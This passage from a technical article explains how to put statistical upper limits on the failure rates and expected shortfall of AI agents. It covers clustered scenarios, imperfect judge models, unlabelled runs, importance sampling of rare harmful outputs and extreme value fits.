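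Research on sharper versions has focused on how close the plug-in estimate is to the true value. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) covers sub-Gaussian losses and sub-exponential losses, whose tails may be as heavy as an exponential distribution's. Its inequality limits the probability that the estimate is too high, so a tester can't turn it into an upper limit on the risk. The inequality also contains constants that depend on the density of losses near the tail threshold, which the tester doesn't know.

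Their sub-Gaussian theorem, as stated, also has conditions that no loss distribution satisfies. It requires $\sigma$ to be smaller than $(q-\mu)/\sqrt{2\ln(1/\beta)}$, where $q$ is the tail threshold and $\beta$ is the probability of exceeding it. But by definition, a sub-Gaussian loss exceeds $q$ with probability at most $e^{-(q-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, so $\sigma$ must be at least this bound.

Mhammedi and colleagues developed a more useful method, which constructs a transformed loss whose ordinary mean equals the expected shortfall of the original, so that inequalities for means apply. If the original loss is sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential, the transformed one essentially is too. The resulting bounds have explicit constants that are sharper than those of earlier work on unbounded losses, including a method by Bhat and Prashanth that also handles losses with only a few finite moments. The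 tester still has to supply the parameters describing how quickly the tail falls off.

A test can hardly verify those parameters. The altered agent from the impossibility argument, with its one-in-a-million catastrophe, passes any check on 1,000 losses about as often as the original agent does. Estimating $\sigma$ from the sample has the same problem as the large-sample intervals. Suppose again that a severe harm scores 100, and that a test finds 98 minor harms and no severe ones. The sample standard deviation is 0.06, and using it in the bound for a known standard deviation gives an upper limit of about 0.29. The true standard deviation is 4.5, and the true expected shortfall is 4.19.

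More runs shift the problem to rarer events but do not remove it. Fitting a model to the largest observed losses replaces the assumption about $\sigma$ with one about the shape of the tail. A credible value for $\sigma$ has to come from knowledge of how the system can cause harm, such as its permissions or a cap on its spending. A developer who can enforce such restrictions can usually state a maximum loss directly, and the fixed-threshold limit then needs no assumption about the tail.

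## Correcting for dependent tests and scoring errors

All the limits so far, including those valid at every sample size, assume independent runs and correct scores. Tests of AI agents often violate both assumptions. A tester may write 100 scenarios, run the agent ten times in each and use another language model to score the 1,000 results. Runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, and the scoring model makes mistakes.

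### Finding the independent unit

The independent unit is whatever a tester would draw afresh when repeating the whole test. If a new test would use new scenarios, the unit is the scenario, however many runs each one receives. Prompts rewritten from one request form a single unit, called a prompt family, and so do questions about the same document. An agent's steps within a run depend on its earlier steps, so the full trajectory counts once, even if the judge scores every step.

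It is easy to overlook that test items share an origin. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates and fills each with different details. Its 250 templates come from only 100 original questions, each with versions at two or three difficulty levels. Qiu first split the templates at each level separately into a pilot group and a group for checking the predictions. As a result, most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the other group through a template of another difficulty. Qiu then repeated the analysis with a split by original question.

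The unit also depends on what the tester wants to claim. If the claim covers only the 100 scenarios in the test, and the runs within each scenario are independent, 1,000 runs without a failure still give a 95% upper limit of 0.30% on the average failure rate over those scenarios. Differences in failure rate between scenarios don't invalidate this limit, because for a given average they only make a test without failures less likely. A claim about other scenarios of the same kind is harder to support, because the test included only 100 scenarios.

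### The design effect

The *design effect* measures how much clustering increases the variance of an observed failure rate. Let $m$ be the number of runs per scenario, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single result and $\rho$ the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. The sum of the $m$ results has $m$ variance terms and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by the variance of $m$ independent results gives

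$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m\sigma^2}=1+(m-1)\rho.$$

$\rho$ is 0 if every scenario has the same failure rate and the runs are otherwise independent, and 1 if each scenario either always fails or never fails.

With 100 scenarios, ten runs each and $\rho=0.3$, the design effect is $1+9\times0.3=3.7$. The *effective number of observations* is $1{,}000/3.7$, or about 270. More runs per scenario would add little, since even unlimited repetition of the 100 scenarios could not raise the effective number above $100/0.3\approx333$. (Runs with unequal weights also have an effective number, which depends on the weights.)

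With an effective sample size of 270, the exact formula for a test with no failures gives an upper limit of 1.10%. This limit is approximate because the exact formula requires a binomial distribution and the design effect corrects only the variance. When a test has no failures, the approximation is conservative, provided that $\rho$ is 0.3. An agent with that correlation and a failure rate of 1.10% has at most a 2.9% chance of completing the test without a failure, however its failures are spread over the scenarios.

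The correction requires a value for $\rho$, but a test without failures gives no information about it because all the results are the same. Consider an agent that fails in 80% of runs on 1.4% of scenarios and never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 1.12%, $\rho$ is about 0.8, and it has a 24% chance of completing all 1,000 runs without a failure. After such a result, a tester who assumed $\rho=0.3$ would report an upper limit below the true rate.

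### Counting scenarios instead of runs

A tester can get a valid limit without knowing $\rho$ by counting the scenarios that contain any failure. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a newly drawn scenario produces at least one failure in its ten runs. The scenarios are independent, so the number with a failure is binomial and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) limit applies to $\theta$. The probability that a given run fails can't exceed the probability that at least one of the ten runs fails, so the run failure rate $p$ is at most $\theta$. If none of 100 scenarios contains a failure,

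$$p\ \le\ \theta\ \le\ 1-0.05^{1/100}=2.95\%$$

with 95% confidence. The runs within a scenario may depend on each other in any way.

This limit is almost ten times the 0.30% that 1,000 independent runs would give, but no valid method can lower it without information about the clustering. An agent that always fails in 2.9% of scenarios, and never in the others, still has a 5.3% chance of a clean test. One run per scenario would have given the same limit as ten. Repeated runs do help find intermittent failures. If an agent fails a scenario in 20% of runs, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten runs will fail.

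When failures do occur, counting scenarios can be wasteful. Suppose two of the 100 scenarios contain one failure each. The limit on $\theta$ is 6.16%, although only 0.2% of the runs failed. The tester can improve on this by separating scenarios with one failure, which account for only a tenth of their runs, from scenarios with two or more. With 97.5% confidence for each statement, the share of scenarios with any failure is at most 7.04%, and the share with two or more is at most 3.62%. The run failure rate is then at most

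$$0.1\times7.04\%+0.9\times3.62\%\approx3.96\%.$$

Counting scenarios also works for expected shortfall. In the fixed-threshold formula, the tester replaces the limit on the share of runs above the threshold with the limit on the share of scenarios in which any run exceeds it. On the running example's severity scale, 100 scenarios without a severe failure give an upper limit of 0.67 on the expected shortfall of the worst 5%, compared with 0.248 for 1,000 independent runs. For methods that need the sorted losses, the tester can keep one run per scenario, chosen at random before looking at the scores.

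### Simulated clusters

Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual corrections on simulated benchmarks with groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. For each benchmark, they drew an overall accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, and also drew a number $d$ that controls the clustering. They then drew each group's accuracy from a Beta distribution centred on the overall accuracy. The correlation between two questions in a group is $1/(1+d)$, and its median over their simulations is 0.59, so the clustering was usually strong.

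They compared intervals that ignore the groups with two that allow for them. *Clustered standard errors*, which Evan Miller recommended for language-model tests in 2024, add the observed covariances within groups to the usual variance. The other method uses a Bayesian model with the same structure as the simulation. In small tests, the normal interval had the wrong coverage with or without clustered standard errors. Only the clustered Bayesian interval had the right coverage at every sample size.

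The clustered standard error has the same defect as the ordinary one. When a test produces no failures, the estimated variance and covariances are all zero, so the upper limit is also zero.

The Bayesian model avoids this collapse, but its result depends on the prior for the clustering. For 100 scenarios with ten runs each and no failures, it gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.8%. An agent that always fails in 2% of scenarios would pass this test without a failure 13% of the time, so the limit would be too low for this agent more than 5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of accuracy, and the interval's coverage stayed close to the stated level. But when they fixed the accuracy at single values, they still drew $d$ from the distribution that the model assumes.

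| Method, after 100 clean scenarios with ten runs each | 95% upper limit | What it assumes beyond independent scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Exact limit for 1,000 runs | 0.30% | No correlation within scenarios |
| Exact limit for 270 runs | 1.10% | $\rho=0.3$ |
| Clustered Bayesian model | 1.8% | The priors for the failure rate and the clustering |
| Exact limit for 100 scenarios | 2.95% | Nothing |

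### How strong clustering is in practice

Qiu measured the effect on real benchmark results by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems that a small mathematics model had answered. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. The correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74, so by the design effect the second kind of set was equivalent to only about 13 independent problems. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide for both kinds of set, and its coverage fell from 99% with different templates to 51% with repeated ones.

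Widening the interval by the square root of the design effect, with $\rho$ estimated from separate pilot questions, restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the clustered sets. Resampling whole templates from the evaluated set worked less well, reaching only 85% coverage with ten templates. Ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ, and the first method got that information from the pilot questions.

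Clustering was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. The median correlation within a repository was about 0.03. Forty tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random, because 20 came from each repository. The correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of the systems tested. Qiu therefore treats a value from earlier systems as a planning figure for a typical new system, and warns that a correlation measured on one model may not apply to another.

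Problems can also be correlated because they share a subject and difficulty, even if they don't share a source. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500, another set of math problems, by subject and difficulty and found a correlation of 0.40. When each test set came from only 12 of the 35 groups, the ordinary interval covered the true score 58% of the time. Coverage rose to 99% when every set had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. Testers should fix this mix first, then measure the remaining correlation.

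These results concern accuracy, and severe failures may cluster differently. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources, since predictions from six questions had errors ranging from −38% to +20%. A pilot of that size may contain too few severe failures to estimate their correlation, or none at all. For a claim about rare failures, using the scenario count as the sample size is safer than applying a design effect estimated from accuracy scores.

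### One response per prompt

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first posted in December 2025) argues against relying on a single response to each prompt, even though repeated runs add so little to a clean test that a tester might use every run on a new prompt. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 responses to each request from each model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

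For Llama 3.1 8B, a single randomly chosen response was labeled differently from the majority of the 20 responses for about 7.5% of prompts. When Larsen compared single responses with the majority at the same temperature, they disagreed for 1.3% of prompts at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

This 7.5% error rate applies to labelling individual prompts, not to the estimated failure rate. One random response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the run failure rate, because prompts that look too safe offset, on average, those that look too dangerous. For a fixed number of runs, testing new prompts also gives more information about that rate than repeating prompts.

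Testers need to sample repeated responses when the claim concerns a particular prompt or a user who can try again. Among prompt-model pairs with at least one full compliance, the median expected number of attempts to get one was two. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and ten or more for deployment decisions, to make the majority label reliable. But a majority label is a poor measure of tail risk. If a model complies with a dangerous request 10% of the time, a majority of three responses will comply in only 2.8% of tests. Ten responses will include at least one compliance 65% of the time, so a tester looking for rare failures should record any failure, not just the majority label.

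### When the judge misses failures

Even 1,000 independent runs give a misleading limit if the judge overlooks some of the failures. Let $s$ be the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real failures that it flags, and let $f$ be its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless runs that it flags. The probability that the judge flags a run is

$$q=s\,p+f(1-p).$$

The second term can't be negative, so $q$ is at least $sp$ and the failure rate $p$ is at most $q/s$. The tester computes the exact upper limit on $q$ from the number of flagged runs and divides it by the sensitivity $s$ to get the limit on $p$. If the judge flags none of 1,000 runs, the limit on $q$ is 0.299%, which is also the limit on $p$ if the judge is perfect. If the judge is known to catch 80% of failures, the limit on $p$ rises to $0.299\%/0.8\approx0.37\%$.

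In practice the tester also has to estimate the judge's sensitivity. Suppose the judge catches 16 of 20 known failures. The observed sensitivity is 80%, but its exact 95% lower limit is only 59.9%, so the limit on $p$ becomes $0.299\%/0.599\approx0.50\%$. Each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the result holds with 90% joint confidence. For 95% joint confidence, the tester needs 97.5% confidence in each, which raises the limit on $p$ to 0.65%. If the judge had caught all 20 known failures, the limit on $p$ at 90% joint confidence would have been 0.35%.

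Dividing the bound from the scenario count by the fraction of failures the judge catches corrects for the failures it misses. If the judge flags nothing in 100 scenarios and is known to catch 80% of failures, the run failure rate is at most $2.95\%/0.8\approx3.7\%$.

This correction requires that the known failures resemble those the agent would commit in the test. A judge that recognises 80% of crude failures may miss most of the subtle ones. The known failures must also arise independently, because 20 variants of one failure may test the same weakness 20 times.

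Comparing two judges shows how large the problem could be. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same set of about 35,000 responses. They agreed on 89.1%, mostly refusals. Claude labelled 2,915 responses as full compliance, but Llama agreed on only 49% of these and labelled 32% as refusals. If Claude's labels were correct, Llama's sensitivity to full compliance would be 49%, and a test with no flagged runs in 1,000 would give a limit of 0.62%. However, either judge could be wrong, and Larsen did not check their labels against human ones.

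### When false alarms outnumber failures

A judge that flags harmless runs makes the upper limit too high, which is safe but can make the limit useless. Suppose the agent has the running example's severe-failure rate of 0.2%, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 1% of harmless runs. In 1,000 runs, the judge flags about two real failures and ten harmless runs. Twelve flags give an upper limit of about 1.9%, almost ten times the true rate.

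If the tester knows the error rates, solving the equation for $p$ corrects the limit to

$$p_U=\frac{q_U-f}{s-f},$$

where $q_U$ is the upper limit on the flag rate. With $f$ known to be exactly 1%, the limit falls from 1.9% to about 0.9%. It is still nearly five times the true rate, because the number of false alarms varies by about three from test to test and so hides a difference of two real failures.

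The limit on the failure rate is looser when the false-alarm rate $f$ has to be estimated. If the judge flagged ten of 1,000 runs known to be harmless, a cautious tester would use the 95% lower limit on $f$, which is 0.54%. The limit on the failure rate would then be 1.4% at 90% joint confidence.

The upper confidence limit on the failure rate falls slowly as the number of runs grows. To bring it below 0.1%, a tester with an error-free judge needs 2,995 runs without a failure. If the judge has a known false-alarm rate of 1%, the tester needs about 27,000 runs for a 50% chance of reaching the same limit, even if the agent never fails.

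Random variation in the judge's labels can by itself cause enough false alarms to matter. Larsen found that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. The second figure implies that at least 1.8% of the labels differed from the one the judge would usually give to the same text. Many of these differences may be between refusal and partial compliance, but a tester measuring a 0.2% failure rate can't ignore them.

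The practical remedy is for people to review every flagged run, which means reading about a dozen transcripts per 1,000 runs. This removes most false alarms but does not recover failures that the judge missed. The tester can then increase the judge's sensitivity by setting it to flag more readily, which adds transcripts to read.

### When only some runs have labels

Sometimes nobody finds out whether a run failed. Reviewers may check only the runs that someone reported, or an agent's action may cause harm that appears only in another company's records. If failures are less likely than successes to be labelled, the labelled runs make the agent look safer than it is.

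Mansouri (2026) gives an extreme example in *Hidden Tails*. Predictions are wrong for 18% of cases and right for the rest, but only 4% of the wrong predictions get a label, compared with 95% of the right ones. The failure rate among labelled cases is about 0.9% instead of 18%. For the worst 15% of outcomes, expected shortfall is 0.06 among the labelled cases and 1.00 in the whole population. Collecting more data through the same process would not reveal the difference.

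Any limit on the true risk therefore needs an assumption about the unlabelled cases. Mansouri uses a number $\Gamma$ that limits how much the odds of failure can differ between labelled and unlabelled cases with the same recorded characteristics. If labelled cases fail at rate $p_1$, unlabelled ones fail at a rate of at most

$$\frac{\Gamma p_1}{1-p_1+\Gamma p_1}.$$

Suppose a quarter of an agent's runs have labels, 1% of those are failures and $\Gamma$ is 3. The unlabelled runs may then fail up to 2.94% of the time, so the overall failure rate can be as high as 2.46%. If the unlabelled runs' odds of failure are instead three times lower than the labelled runs', the overall rate is 0.50%, which is the minimum. Expected shortfall for the worst 5% of these pass-or-fail outcomes therefore lies between 0.10 and 0.49. Unlimited data would determine the ends of this range exactly but would not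 make it narrower, and Mansouri proves that every value inside it is compatible with the data.

The assumption is dangerous when the labelled runs contain no failures, because setting $p_1$ to the observed rate of zero makes the formula give zero for the unlabelled runs too, whatever finite value $\Gamma$ has. A tester should therefore use the upper limit on $p_1$ instead of the observed rate. With no failures in 250 labelled runs, that limit is 1.19%. If those runs are a quarter of the total and $\Gamma$ is 3, the overall failure rate is at most 2.9%. Without any assumption about the unlabelled runs, it could be as high as about 75%.

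The labelled data can't show whether $\Gamma$ is large enough. Mansouri tested the method on 53,367 loans with known repayment outcomes by hiding about 55% of the outcomes in 20 ways, with a true $\Gamma$ of 3. With the assumed $\Gamma$ also set to 3, the estimated ranges contained the true expected shortfall in 11 to 14 of the 20 cases, depending on the model and tail fraction. Adding a margin for sampling error raised this to 19 or 20, but the margin was empirical and had no finite-sample guarantee. When the assumed $\Gamma$ was below 2, the ranges without the margin never contained the true value.

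Revealing some of the hidden outcomes can reduce the uncertainty. Mansouri ranks hidden cases by how much their labels could narrow the range per unit of cost. On the loan data, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity at a fixed loss threshold, compared with 16% when cases were chosen at random. Ranking cases only by the uncertainty of the outcome removed almost none of it. The gain depended on prediction errors whose size varied greatly with the outcome. In a pass-or-fail test, every failure has the same loss, so the advantage over random choice may be much smaller.

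Random selection also helps a safety claim because a tester doesn't have to assume a value for $\Gamma$. If the tester picks 250 runs at random and reviewers find no failures, the exact limit of 1.19% applies to the failure rate among all runs of that kind. When a judge has already screened the runs, people can review every flagged run and a random sample of the rest. If they find no failures in a sample of 250 unflagged runs, the same limit applies to the failure rate among all unflagged runs, and the tester doesn't need a set of known failures to measure the judge's sensitivity.

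## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

Plain sampling becomes impractical when failures are rare. To show that an agent fails in fewer than one in a million runs, a tester needs about three million independent runs without a failure. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by drawing runs from a distribution in which failures are more common and then correcting for the change. *Extreme value theory* extrapolates from the bad outcomes in a test to worse ones that the test did not produce. Both can estimate failure rates too low for a plain test of the same size to measure, but neither gives an upper limit with finite-sample coverage unless the tester makes an assumption that the data can't confirm.

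### Importance sampling

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the tested model produces output $x$, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if that output is a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester draws $n$ outputs from another distribution $Q$, called the *proposal*, and computes

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,h(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The weight $w$ undoes the change of distribution. If the proposal produces some failure 1,000 times as often as the tested model does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. As long as $Q$ gives every possible failure a positive probability, the estimate is unbiased at every sample size, which means that its average over repeated tests equals the true rate $p$. Its variance is

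$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac1n\left(\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2\,h(x)}{Q(x)}-p^2\right).$$

A failure that is much less likely under $Q$ than under $P$ adds a great deal to this variance. An ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the tested model. Every weight would then equal $p$ and the variance would be zero, but the tester would need to know $p$ already to construct this proposal.

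A more realistic aim is to raise the probability of every failure by a similar factor. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000 and the proposal makes every failure 1,000 times as likely. A sample of 500 outputs then contains about 50 failures, and the standard error of the estimated rate is about 13% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 555,000 outputs to be as precise.

Testers often check the weights by computing the effective number of observations,

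$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

This equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when a single weight dominates. A low value is a useful warning, but a high value gives only weak reassurance because the formula includes only the outputs the tester happened to draw.

### How the estimate can miss a type of failure

Suppose an agent can fail by deleting backups or by leaking passwords. The proposal makes deletions far more common but makes leaks slightly rarer.

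| Failure | Rate in the tested agent | Rate under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes backups | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.00005 |
| Leaks passwords | 0.00004 | 0.00001 | 4 |

The true failure rate is 0.00005. No leak occurs in 99% of tests with 1,000 runs from the proposal. A test without a leak contains about 200 deletions, which give an estimate of 0.00001 with a standard error of 0.0000006. The 95% upper limit from the normal approximation is 0.000011, less than a quarter of the true rate.

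The effective number of observations is about 200 for the failures alone and, if the harmless runs have roughly equal weights, about 800 for the whole test, so it does not reveal the problem. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single leak with a weight of 4 raises the estimate to about 0.004, 80 times the true rate. These rare overestimates make the estimate unbiased. The estimate's true standard error is 0.0004, more than 600 times the reported one and almost twice that of 1,000 plain runs.

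A tester can get a finite-sample upper limit on the tested model's failure rate $p$ by assuming that every failure is at least $R$ times as likely under the proposal as in the tested model. The failure rate under the proposal is then at least $Rp$, so the tester can divide the exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper limit on that rate by $R$. With $R=100$ and no failures in 1,000 runs under the proposal, the limit on $p$ is 0.00003. But the assumption has to hold for failures that nobody has seen, and in the example it fails for leaks.

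Mixing in runs from the original model bounds the weights without this assumption. If each run comes from the original model with probability $\alpha$ and from an altered model otherwise, no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. But this doesn't lower the guaranteed limit on the failure rate. With $\alpha=0.1$, only about 100 of 1,000 runs come from the original model, and a failure that the altered model never produces can appear only in those. If the test finds no failures, that failure's rate could still be as high as about 3%. Running the original model alone 1,000 times gives a limit ten times lower, also without an assumption about unseen failures.

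### Tests on language models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to five safety-trained models, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The proposal for each model was a version altered to give harmful answers more readily, with adjustments to keep it close to the original. They chose its settings on 10% of the requests, then used the same proposal for all 313.

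As a reference, they drew 10,000 ordinary answers to each request from each model. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave a single answer made of its most likely words, but for 74.0% of the requests, at least one of the 10,000 answers was harmful. The figures for Olmo 3 7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Importance sampling with 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with the reference. Angell and colleagues report that it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate rates near $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts, using 20 questions for each behaviour. They found that the advantage over plain sampling was larger for rarer behaviours.

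The paper gives only point estimates from importance sampling, with no confidence intervals, and does not measure coverage. Agreement with the reference shows that the estimates are often close, but not how often the true value would fall below an upper limit.

The comparison also excludes requests with no harmful answers among the 10,000 reference samples. For Olmo 3 7B, this leaves only about 56 of the 313 requests. A request with a true rate of $10^{-5}$ has a 90% chance of being excluded, and if it is included, its reference estimate is at least ten times too high. The experiment therefore supports the method for rates of about $10^{-4}$ and above. Some of the reported estimates are far lower, including one of $5.0\times10^{-12}$ for Phi-4. Ten thousand samples can't confirm an estimate that low, which could also result from a proposal that misses the main type of failure.

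The wording of a request can matter more than sampling error. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. One rewording of the request estimated at $5.0\times10^{-12}$ had an estimated rate of $1.5\times10^{-3}$. They then checked such differences by directly sampling 100 answers for each of 100 requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their most harmful rewordings. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence of how a model responds to a topic.

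*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) provides better evidence about the size of the errors. The researchers used a modified language model as the proposal and tested it on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as $10^{-9}$. The tested models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For each event rarer than $10^{-7}$ in the smaller model, they repeated the estimate, using 128 samples each time, and measured the error that 95% of the estimates stayed within. Across these events, that error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

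Yang and colleagues chose this measure because a limited number of repetitions can miss the rare, very large errors that dominate the mean squared error. It resembles a coverage measurement, but it applies to events whose true probabilities the researchers could establish by other means. A tester who multiplied an estimate by 16 to get an upper limit for a complex agent failure would be assuming that the proposal covers that failure as well as it covered the test events.

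Other methods sample only from the original model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes one that periodically shifts the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. It needs no proposal, but a failure that begins with harmless text may still receive few samples.

*Multilevel* methods divide the path to a rare event into stages and multiply the conditional probabilities. Eight stages with a probability of 10% each give an overall probability of $10^{-8}$. These methods need a score that rises as the model gets closer to failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses such a method to estimate how often random inputs make a model produce a particular word. It notes that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the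 rarest words, so it estimates their probability as zero. An estimate of zero can't serve as an upper limit, whether it comes from importance sampling or from a plain test that finds no failures.

### Choosing which steps to sample

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces tail-influence sampling, a method for estimating expected shortfall (ES). The method allocates the testing budget without changing the system's behaviour. The tester must be able to restart a workflow at any chosen step, for instance just before a model reviews a proposed answer.

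The tester first samples every step a few times in a pilot and estimates a number $\sigma_g$ for each step $g$, which measures how much a single result from that step typically changes the estimated expected shortfall. With $n_g$ further samples of each step, the variance of the final estimate is approximately

$$\sum_g\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}.$$

For a fixed total number of samples $N$, the variance is smallest when $n_g$ is proportional to $\sigma_g$. If two steps have $\sigma_g$ equal to 1 and 3, the best split is 25% and 75%, which gives a variance of $16/N$ instead of $20/N$ for an equal split. The gain can be much larger when only one of many steps affects the tail.

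Bourigault and colleagues estimated the average result in the worst 10% of runs on CliffWalking, a simulated grid where an agent has to avoid a cliff. With the same number of simulated steps, their method's mean squared error was 41% lower than when they allocated samples by how often the agent visited each state, and 76% lower than when they used complete runs.

The method can fail if the pilot misses a rare but serious outcome, because the method then takes too few samples from the step that produces that outcome. This happened in workflows where a language model answered a multiple-choice question and then reviewed its answer, for six model calls in total. The basic method had a larger error than equal allocation for two of the six models. Averaging its allocation with one based on visit frequency corrected this and reduced the error to between 6% and 9% of the error under equal allocation.

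Bourigault and colleagues also identify a case in which focusing on the tail has no advantage. If fewer than a fraction $\beta$ of runs cause any harm, the worst $\beta$ of outcomes includes all of them, so

$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta=\frac{E(L)}{\beta}.$$

This extends the pass-or-fail formula $p/\beta$ to graded harms. The best allocation for estimating expected shortfall is then the same as for estimating the average loss. An agent whose only harms are rare, severe failures falls into this case.

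The method's guarantees are asymptotic. They apply to a fixed system as the budget grows and don't hold uniformly as failures become rarer. Bourigault and colleagues state that guarantees on the error at a finite budget remain an open problem.

### Fitting the extreme tail

Extreme value theory uses a mathematical regularity in the largest losses. For a wide class of continuous distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

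$$P(L-u>y\mid L>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail like that of a Pareto distribution with index $a=1/\xi$. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the formula becomes that of an exponential tail, and a negative $\xi$ means that losses have a maximum. The tester picks $u$, fits $\sigma$ and $\xi$ to the $N_u$ losses above it and estimates the probability of a larger loss $x$ as

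$$P(L>x)\approx\frac{N_u}{n}\left(1+\frac{\xi(x-u)}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, describe how the same fit gives the tail threshold $q$ and expected shortfall. If $u$ is no higher than $q$ and $\xi$ is below 1,

$$q\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{n\beta}{N_u}\right)^{-\xi}-1\right],\qquad \mathrm{ES}_\beta\approx q+\frac{\sigma+\xi(q-u)}{1-\xi}.$$

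Suppose 50 of 1,000 losses exceed 2, and the fit gives $\sigma=1$ and $\xi=0.2$. The worst 1% of losses are then estimated to start at about 3.9 and to average about 5.6, which is the expected shortfall. The estimated probability of a loss above 10 is 0.00042. At that rate, about two in three tests of 1,000 losses would contain no loss that large.

This extrapolation is very sensitive to the shape $\xi$. With many losses above the threshold, the standard error of the fitted $\xi$ is approximately $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{N_u}$, which is 0.17 here. Values of 0 and 0.4 are therefore each little more than one standard error from 0.2. With the same $\sigma$, the probability of a loss above 10 would be 0.000017 if $\xi$ were 0, and 0.0014, about 80 times as high, if $\xi$ were 0.4.

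Intervals from such a fit are asymptotic in two ways. The generalised Pareto formula becomes exact only as the threshold $u$ rises towards the largest possible loss, and the normal approximation for the fitted parameters only as the number of losses above $u$ grows. In a test of fixed size, these requirements conflict because a higher threshold leaves fewer losses to fit. Troop and colleagues choose the threshold with a series of goodness-of-fit tests, but acknowledge that the usual interval ignores the error in the tail model and that this error generally biases the estimate even in large samples.

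Expected shortfall can't be bounded without assumptions about the largest losses, even with a generalised Pareto fit, because the formula may hold only above a threshold that no run in the test reached. The method is also useless for the severity scale in the running example, where only one possible score lies above 0.2.

### How tail fits produce false results

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether the fitted shape $\xi$ reveals differences between language models that their average scores and average tail scores do not. Four models completed prompts that tend to elicit offensive text, and the Detoxify classifier scored each completion from 0 to 1. Before the main runs, Zhou set requirements for the number of observations, the quality of the fit and its stability across thresholds.

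In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, the worst 5% contained only 100 completions, when at least 500 were required. The pilot seemed to show that adding random noise to one model's inputs raised the shape parameter $\xi$ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject any of the pilot fits, so a good fit doesn't show that there are enough data to estimate $\xi$. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 with 80% probability takes at least 1,570 observations above the threshold for each model, or about 31,400 prompts.

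The scores' upper limit of 1 caused another false result. For the worst 5% of completions, the four models had fitted shapes between 0.91 and 1.21, which would normally indicate very heavy tails. At $\xi\ge 1$ the fitted expected shortfall is infinite, which is impossible for a score that can't exceed 1. Zhou then applied the logit transformation, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, which has no maximum. The transformed scores had light tails, with shapes between −0.18 and 0 for the worst 1%. This corrects the shape estimate, but expected shortfall on the new scale is no longer the average of the original harm scores.

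After this correction, Zhou compared every pair of models at five thresholds, from the worst 5% to the worst 1%. One pair appeared to differ at the 3% threshold, but no pair did at the other four. Zhou rejected that result because the fitted shape for one of the two models changed too much between neighbouring thresholds. An analyst who had tried only the 3% threshold could have reported a difference.

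The study is stronger as a warning about false results than as evidence that tail shapes don't matter. Only one of the six pairs had average and tail scores similar enough for a fair comparison. The final fits used about 300 completions per model (the worst 1% of 30,000), below Zhou's own minimum of 500. In simulations, the full procedure detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time, even with 1,570 observations above the threshold.

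### From a small test to deployment

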